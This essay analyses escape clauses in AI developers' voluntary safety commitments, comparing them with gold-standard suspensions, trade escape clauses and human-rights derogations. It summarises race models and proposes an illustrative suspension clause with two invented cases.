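During the Napoleonic Wars, anyone could compare the market price of gold with the official one and get some idea of how far people trusted the paper pound. AI safety commitments have no such price. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the evidence of lost trust came from commentary. The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all developers' safety promises worthless. Such commentary doesn't show how many people changed their minds, or by how much. Share prices don't measure this trust either, because investors may pay more for a company that drops a costly promise.

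Monetary prices were also hard to interpret. The gold premium moved with demand for gold as well as with trust, and economists still disagree about what old bond prices show. But a government could see its credibility falling from week to week, while an AI developer may not learn that it has lost credibility until it needs others to rely on its word.

### Developers help to cause the emergency

The wars that led governments to suspend monetary rules mostly had causes outside the monetary system, but the escape clauses in AI safety commitments mostly depend on what rival developers do. A developer that lowers its safeguards to keep up with a rival therefore gives others a reason to lower theirs.

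In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether such a race is inevitable. In their model, two companies that care only about profit choose how fast to advance, and each can see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the companies can go. Once the leading model gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

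If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, mutual restraint is stable but a race is not. In between, either can be stable, because a company that expects its rival to race no matter what does best to race too. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down against such a rival expects about 1.5 per cent less profit than if it kept racing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler game with the same pattern. Two safe players earn 59 each. A player who is unsafe against a safe opponent earns 121.6, but may lose everything in a disaster. Being unsafe against a safe opponent is therefore the better choice only if the chance of disaster is below about 51 per cent. Against an unsafe opponent, a safe player earns just 5.4, so being unsafe is better unless the chance of disaster is above 92 per cent. Between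 these figures, each player does best to copy the other. Obstfeld found the same kind of self-confirming outcomes when people expected a devaluation.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. Gan models three developers, each choosing a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at one would ruin all three, but finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. The main scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if all three race. A common rule would cut this to 6 per cent, but a voluntary pledge to follow the same limit would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up.

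By Gan's figures, if only one developer kept to the limit, the others would slow down a little and the chance of catastrophe would fall by 18 percentage points, to 57 per cent. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. Gan's figures support this only in part, since the fall is a large benefit, though much smaller than that of a common rule.

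The two models probably differ on voluntary restraint because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other over time, while Gan's developers cannot. This suggests a defence of letting developers abandon safety commitments in response to rivals. A developer may be able to restrain a rival by threatening to speed up if the rival does, whereas a government could not prevent an invasion by threatening to leave the gold standard.

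In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this threat can sustain restraint without being permanent. A company that has fallen behind can race until it catches up, after which both slow down again, provided they have not gone too far beyond what is safe. This is much like suspending a monetary rule and later returning to it. But each company has to see the other's progress in time. If new models stay hidden until release, a company can build a lead before its rival responds, and in part of the middle range restraint fails if that delay is too long.

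### No parliament or court stands over the promise

Ministers who suspended the Bank Charter Act had to defend themselves in Parliament, whereas a developer that sets aside its own policy answers mainly to its board. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original aim of such policies was to make companies prepare their safeguards urgently. The commitments didn't have to be ironclad for that purpose, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. But embarrassment does less to restrain a company that has decided to change its policy.

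Recent voluntary agreements have not changed this much. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia and five leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. If its audits led developers to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, and further if developers did not respond by racing faster.

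Qi models two companies that are deciding when to release a product. Waiting makes the product better and safer, but the first to release wins more customers. Merely announcing that they will wait changes nothing, but both companies can wait much longer if others can see and punish a breach. In the model's units of time, they release at 0.38 without commitments and at 2.40 with credible ones, while the best date for society is 2.64. The calculation assumes that a company that has promised to wait cannot release early, so it shows what a binding promise would be worth but not how to make one binding.

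*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers are punished for breaking safety agreements. Developers race in pairs, and others copy the strategies that do well. Unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast but may lose everything. A pair can agree beforehand to be safe. If one of them then cheats, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. Developers who never agreed to be safe are not punished.

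With these speeds, safety is better for the group when the chance of disaster is above about 33 per cent, but unsafe developers win out until it reaches about 78 per cent. Between these two levels, agreements made unsafe development less common. But when developers lost a lot by punishing a cheat, some agreed to be safe and then cheated. These models of races test whether developers keep a promise, but none includes a written escape clause, so they don't show whether a promise survives a suspension.

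In one way a company is easier to bind than the governments that left gold, because a state can fine it or stop its work. A sovereign state can rewrite its own laws, and in *Perry* the US government paid nothing even though the court held that it had no right to break its promise. The lack of a parliament or court to oversee AI companies' safety commitments is therefore partly lawmakers' choice. But a government may also use its power to loosen a safety commitment, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

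In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how hard it is for a state to bind itself, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that looks large today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. The country's leaders or their aims might also change. Spending money now to show good faith would not help, because an aggressive government would spend it too while it waited for its chance. Putting something at risk would be more convincing. For example, the United States could keep computer chips in another country that could seize them if it broke its word.

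Patell and Guest conclude that such a promise is hard to make credible if the United States is certain to gain overwhelming power. It is easier if adversaries are unsure of this, because a modest reassurance may then be enough to dissuade them from attacking first. Growing power probably creates the same problem for companies. Britain still needed lenders in 1821, so its reputation still mattered. But a developer whose models had become far more valuable during a suspension might no longer care about the fine or criticism that was supposed to make it return to its rule.

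### AI moves in months

Britain took 24 years to return to gold, and the United States took 17. In the scenario behind Gan's models, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months if nobody slows down. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If that is roughly right, even a three-month suspension could coincide with most of the danger the rule was meant to reduce.

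A delay can also make an agreement harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months ahead. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes work makes faster progress the later it starts. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at first, but only 5.7 after two years. The countries therefore have to monitor each other more closely as the pause continues. In the main example, after about 19 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months. Gan's values for winning and surviving are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts, but the model shows how terms that worked at the start of a suspension could fail before its end.

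However, some monetary suspensions lasted only weeks or months, as in 1857 and 1914. Fast progress can shorten an AI suspension too, if the developer can build the missing safeguards in a few weeks.

### The right safeguard changes

In 1819 everyone knew that returning to the old parity meant paying gold at £3 17s 10½d an ounce. But a developer that suspends a safeguard in 2026 and restores it in 2028 may find that it no longer protects anything, because both the models and the people trying to misuse them have changed.

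A developer could instead promise to return to a certain level of risk. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap for each company, for example a 1 per cent monthly risk of existential catastrophe. The cap could stay the same while the safeguards changed. But Gan points out that nobody knows how productive safety research is. In one scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the assumed rate, this would take at least 17 months, even with all the developer's computing power. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, but the developer would have only 30 before a rival might take the lead. A developer that had promised both the cap and the date would then have to break one of those promises.

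An AI company could promise a fixed share of its computing for safety research. Outsiders could check this more easily than a level of risk, but the risk would depend on how well the research went. Under the gold standard, people could check the number the government had promised.

Even so, a known number could be the wrong one, as Britain found after it restored the old parity in 1925.

### Which monetary lessons carry over?

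| Monetary lesson | Does it apply to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of an exit should fall on the people who decide to use it | Yes | Executives, like ministers, may ignore costs that fall on others |
| Expecting an exit can help to cause the emergency | Yes | Developers who expect a race have a reason to race |
| A return needs the means as well as a date | Yes | Safeguards take time to build, as gold reserves did |
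| The emergency must come from outside | With a substitute | Evidence that a rival moved first would have to take the place of a war |
| Prices show whether people expect a return | With a substitute | Someone would have to measure belief in another way |
| Those who suspend a rule answer for it afterwards | With a substitute | A regulator, a court or other developers would have to do what Parliament did |
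| The rule returns at its old level | With a substitute | An assessed level of risk could replace the parity |
| A return makes up for some of the losses | No | It cannot recall stolen weights or undo past risk |
| A very long suspension can still count as keeping the rule | No | Most of the danger may come before the return |

Britain's return to gold in 1821 and America's in 1879 are the best evidence for the contingent rule, but they are poor models for AI because they depend on the two lessons that don't carry over. The suspensions of the Bank Charter Act are more useful because they ended within months and the Bank of England kept paying gold throughout, so noteholders had no losses to recover.

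## What would an AI safety commitment need in order to survive a suspension?

Together, the monetary rules had most of the parts of a good escape clause, but no single rule had all of them. Governments have also written escape clauses into trade agreements and human rights treaties, and political scientists have studied when countries use these clauses and whether they stop using them on time.

### What an exit should cost

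Most trade agreements let a government raise a tariff temporarily if imports are badly hurting one of its industries. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models why governments want this. In the model, two countries repeatedly set their trade barriers. Each gains for a while by raising its own, but both do better in the long run if neither does. Pressure from firms that want protection changes unpredictably, and neither government knows how much the other faces. In each period, a government can keep the agreement, incur a fixed penalty to escape it for that period, or break it and end cooperation for good.

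Suppose future cooperation is worth 10 to a government and the penalty for temporarily raising its barriers is 4. The government keeps its barriers low as long as raising them would gain it less than 4. When the gain is larger, it accepts the penalty, raises its barriers and later returns to the agreement. With a penalty of 12, it would never choose the penalty, because breaking the agreement would lose it only 10. Cooperation would then end the first time raising barriers gained it more than 10. With a penalty of 0.5, the agreement would last, but the government would raise its barriers so often that the agreement would achieve little.

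In this model, a government pays the penalty openly so that the others will go on cooperating. No one has to collect it, and the trade body only has to tell the other governments that the penalty has been paid. This could suit AI developers, who have no court above them, but only if they value one another's cooperation.

A penalty for suspending a commitment does not restrain anyone who can avoid the commitment another way with a smaller penalty. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that used the escape clause had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. It owed them nothing if it instead imposed antidumping duties, which are for goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. Bown (2002) reports that governments took 18 measures under the escape clause between 1987 and 1994, compared with over 700 antidumping measures. Antidumping duties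 also required weaker proof of harm, so compensation was not the only difference between the two.

In the 1990s, negotiators banned another easy way around the escape clause and removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape. But according to *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements*, the World Trade Organization's dispute body overturned many uses of the clause, and governments turned to measures with easier requirements, such as antidumping. An AI developer can avoid using an escape clause by amending its own policy, so the clause will matter only if amending the policy is slower or harder than suspending it.

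### Who announces a suspension and ends it on time

Three major human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights, such as freedom of assembly, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Lawyers call this a derogation. The government must announce the derogation and may never suspend certain protections, including the bans on torture and slavery.

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, in *Emergency and Escape* (2011), collected the notices that governments filed under these treaties and used US State Department reports to identify emergencies. They found 1,193 cases between 1977 and 2007, each a country in a particular year, in which a government could have derogated. Only about 20 per cent of eligible states did. Stable democracies and countries whose courts could overrule the government were the most likely to derogate, and they were also more likely to say how long the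 suspension would last.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues attribute this to domestic politics. A government that has to answer to voters and judges files a notice to persuade them that the restrictions are lawful and temporary, while one that fears neither can break the treaty without filing. International tribunals mostly accepted governments' word that there was an emergency. If the explanation is right, public notice of a suspended AI safeguard will restrain a developer only if employees, customers, regulators or courts can act on it.

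Short terms did not always keep suspensions short. Peru's constitution limits an emergency to sixty days but allows renewal, and Peru filed 264 notices. Israel derogated in 1991 and was still derogating two decades later. But some governments reduced their suspensions in stages. Turkey suspended several rights in ten provinces in August 1990, lifted the restrictions in some of those provinces the next year, and by May 1992 had restored all but one of the rights in the other provinces.

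*Pandemic Pass* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss, 2024) covers 139 countries over the first 15 months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Derogations with a stated time limit lasted 41 days on average. Governments that derogated had an 86 to 89 per cent chance of setting proper time limits on their emergency measures, against 66 per cent for the others. But they were no less likely to violate rights that no government may suspend. Chaudhry and colleagues warn that their results are descriptive, and careful governments may be more likely both to file a notice of derogation and to set time limits.

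### A model clause

The clause below is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. It would apply to a developer that has promised not to release a model with certain dangerous capabilities until specific safeguards are ready.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival has released a model with these capabilities and without equivalent safeguards, or a government has formally declared an emergency that the developer's model could help to end. An outside evaluator confirms this. |
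| Decision | The developer applies. Five people with no financial interest in it decide within 72 hours. In an urgent case, two of them can approve the first 72 hours. |
| Notice | Within 24 hours of the decision, the developer publishes which safeguard it is suspending, why and until when. |
| Floor | The developer keeps protecting the model's weights, testing the model, monitoring its use and reporting incidents. |
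| Term | 30 days, with at most two renewals, each on new evidence. |
| Cost | Senior executives lose 10% of the year's share awards for the first term, 20% for the second and 40% for the third. The company gives up any profit from the suspension. |
| Return | The old rule applies again on the end date. If the safeguard is not ready, the developer withdraws the model. |
| Review | Outside reviewers publish a report within 60 days of the return. |

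Anyone could see that Britain was at war in 1797, but a rival developer's safeguards are much harder to observe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's plan to review "any public evidence" of them, but there may be little. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky had earlier suggested a trigger for when a developer without such commitments was "close to building more capable models than ours", which outsiders could hardly check. Requiring an actual release makes the trigger easier to check, but also later. The strongest objection to a precise trigger is that it may miss the real emergency, as Lowe's conditions would have in 1866.

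The panel takes the role of the ministers who wrote the Bank Charter letters, since the Bank could profit from lending more. The panel's weakness is that it depends on the developer for information. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies a similar problem in trade, where only the government knows how much pressure it is under. Attaching a cost to applying helps, because a developer that applies anyway shows that it thinks the need is real. Anthropic accepts in its policy that third parties would ideally judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

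In 1866, announcing a suspension calmed a panic, which supports giving immediate notice. But attackers could learn from the notice which protection is missing. The developer could give the technical details only to the panel and the authorities, as long as it published the fact of the suspension and its end date.

The floor follows the example of the Bank of England, which kept paying gold while ministers lifted the limit on its notes. METR likewise wanted developers to continue rigorous testing if they invoked its 2023 exit clause. Evidence from human rights treaties is a serious objection to relying on a written floor, because governments violated protected rights despite having one. Someone outside the company would have to check that it kept to the floor during the suspension, since a later review would come too late to prevent a model from being stolen.

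The short time limit on a suspension is modeled on the Federal Reserve's 30-day suspension of 1933. The number of renewals is capped because Parliament repeatedly extended its suspension after 1797. A cap can fail too, because an emergency may outlast it. The developer would then have to follow the rule despite the emergency, break it, or change it openly, as Germany changed its debt brake in 2025.

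American banks returned their emergency notes in 1914 and 1915 while the tax on them was rising. This gives some support for a cost that rises with each renewal, but the right amount is hard to choose. Executives whose existing shares would double in value after a release might willingly give up a year's awards. If the cost were much higher, the company might drop the policy, as governments do in Rosendorff and Milner's model when the penalty is too high.

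The laws that brought back gold in Britain and the United States set a date and supplied the means to meet it. A developer can set aside staff and computing on the first day of the suspension, and Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for safety goals in general. But these resources do not guarantee that research will succeed by a given date. Under the clause, the developer therefore promises to withdraw the model if the safeguard is late, rather than promising that the safeguard will be ready. Withdrawal is expensive once customers depend on the model, so the end date is probably when a developer would be most tempted to break its promise.

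Parliament's inquiries after the suspensions of 1847 and 1857 are the precedent for the review. Reviewers may be too lenient about a reckless suspension that happened to cause no harm, so they should judge any suspension by what the developer knew at the time. They also need some power to act on their findings. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Britain's derogation after the September 2001 attacks was invalid because it applied only to foreigners. A developer's reviewers could at least have the power to bar it from using the clause again for a year.

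The clause also needs to restrict amendments. The developer could promise that changes weakening the rule will take effect only after six months, and never during a suspension. But its board could repeal this promise too, so a binding restriction would require a law, or a contract with someone who could sue to enforce it.

### An invented case: a rival with weak safeguards

Suppose a developer has a model that could help criminals carry out serious cyberattacks, and the filters meant to prevent this need two more months of work. A rival then releases a stronger model with weak safeguards.

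| Day | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rival releases its model, and users get round its safeguards within hours | Rival |
| 1 | The developer applies to release its own model to the public without finished filters | Chief executive |
| 3 | Tests confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected | Outside evaluator |
| 4 | The panel refuses a public release, but lets selected banks, hospitals and software makers use the model to find flaws in their own systems | Panel |
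| 5 | The developer publishes the decision, and the 30 days begin | Developer |
| 35 | The filters are not ready, and the panel renews the suspension after seeing evidence of progress | Panel |
| 65 | The filters pass their tests, and the full rule applies again | Outside evaluator |
| 125 | The review appears | Reviewers |

The panel allows only limited use because a public release would give criminals a second tool without taking away the first. The selected users can repair their systems before criminals find the flaws. By day 65 the executives have lost 30 per cent of their share awards for the year.

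The rival's model may stay available indefinitely without prolonging the suspension, because the return to the commitment depends on the developer's own filters. The commitment is more likely to fail on day 4, after the panel has refused the public release that the developer wanted in order to keep its customers. If the board can amend the policy that evening, the panel has no real power. If the policy is locked for six months, the developer may lose customers to a less careful company, and its investors will press it to remove the lock.

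The clause could also fail if five developers applied at once to five separate panels, each of which considered only the small risk from one more model. A single panel for the whole industry could consider the combined risk, but the companies would first have to agree on its members.

### An invented case: a cyberattack

In the second case, an attack is shutting down hospitals and parts of the power grid. The national cyber agency asks a developer for a new model that is unusually good at finding and repairing software flaws but has not finished its safety tests.

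Two hours after the request, a minister signs a formal declaration of emergency, and the outside evaluator confirms that the declaration and the attack are real. The developer applies at once. By hour 6, two panel members have approved use for 72 hours, on the condition that the model runs only on the developer's computers and engineers check every repair before it reaches a live system. Testing continues meanwhile, because it is part of the floor. By hour 30, the developer has announced the suspension. By hour 78, the full panel must either extend the approval to the end of the 30 days or let it lapse.

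Suppose the panel extends the permission and engineers restore the last hospital on day 12. The agency asks to keep the model in case the attackers return. The permission still ends on day 30, and the panel can renew it only with evidence of a continuing attack. Fear of another attack would not be enough, just as the German court did not let the government save emergency borrowing for later years.

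The panel's first decision is the easiest to get wrong, because the panel has only a few hours, the government is pressing it and people may be dying. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that courts defer heavily to governments at the start of an emergency and become more demanding as it continues. A panel would probably behave the same way, so the strict conditions on use matter more than its first vote. Even these conditions might not be enough, since an untested model could damage the grid or hide a flaw in its repairs.

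The cost is also a problem in this case, because the clause would take a tenth of the executives' share awards for helping in a national emergency, and they might hesitate when speed matters. The panel could waive the cost for the first term when a government makes the request, but it should not do so for renewals, because by then both the government and the developer may want to continue. A government could also use its legal powers to compel the developer. The clause could not prevent this, but a public notice would at least show that the developer was compelled.

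The clause fits the cyberattack better than the rival's release. The attack comes from outside the industry and will probably end, whereas competition between developers continues after any one release.

### When another arrangement would be better

A commitment can reasonably have no exit when breaking it once would do permanent harm and an emergency is unlikely to require breaking it. A promise never to publish the weights of a dangerous model is a good candidate, because a developer can help in a crisis while keeping the weights on its own computers. Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties often lack a temporary exit, although some let a country withdraw after giving notice. They think temporary exits are less common in these treaties because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. But, as in the earlier worked example, people will believe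 a promise with no exit only if the developer would lose a great deal by breaking it.

When nobody can describe the emergency in advance, it is better to break the commitment openly and answer for it afterwards. This avoids the risk that a narrowly written trigger won't cover the emergency, and the threat of punishment discourages casual breaches. The approach worked for the Bank Charter Act, but AI developers have no Parliament to answer to, and they can avoid California's fines by amending their frameworks first. It would be much stronger if lawmakers gave a regulator the power to stop a company's work.

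Discretion with disclosure, which is largely Anthropic's present approach, is best while nobody knows which safeguards work. At that stage a detailed promise may protect the wrong thing, and a company that explains its decisions can correct mistakes quickly. Discretion is a poor choice when others, such as a rival deciding whether to slow down, need to rely on the company's restraint.

A written clause is worth having if people can recognise the emergency, the developer can restore the safeguard within months, and someone outside the company can refuse permission. Some safeguards on model release meet the first two conditions, but the third is mostly not met yet. If a developer adopted the clause today with a panel that could only advise, it would in practice keep its discretion, subject to disclosure and an end date. The end date would still be useful, because by then the developer would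 have to restore the safeguard, withdraw the model or admit publicly that it had done neither.

A developer could also use different arrangements for different promises. It could allow no exceptions to its promise to protect or withhold dangerous weights, use the written clause for safeguards on release, and keep discretion over the details of its tests. Outsiders would then know which promises they could rely on in an emergency, and the developer would not have to defend every change to its tests as if it were a broken promise.
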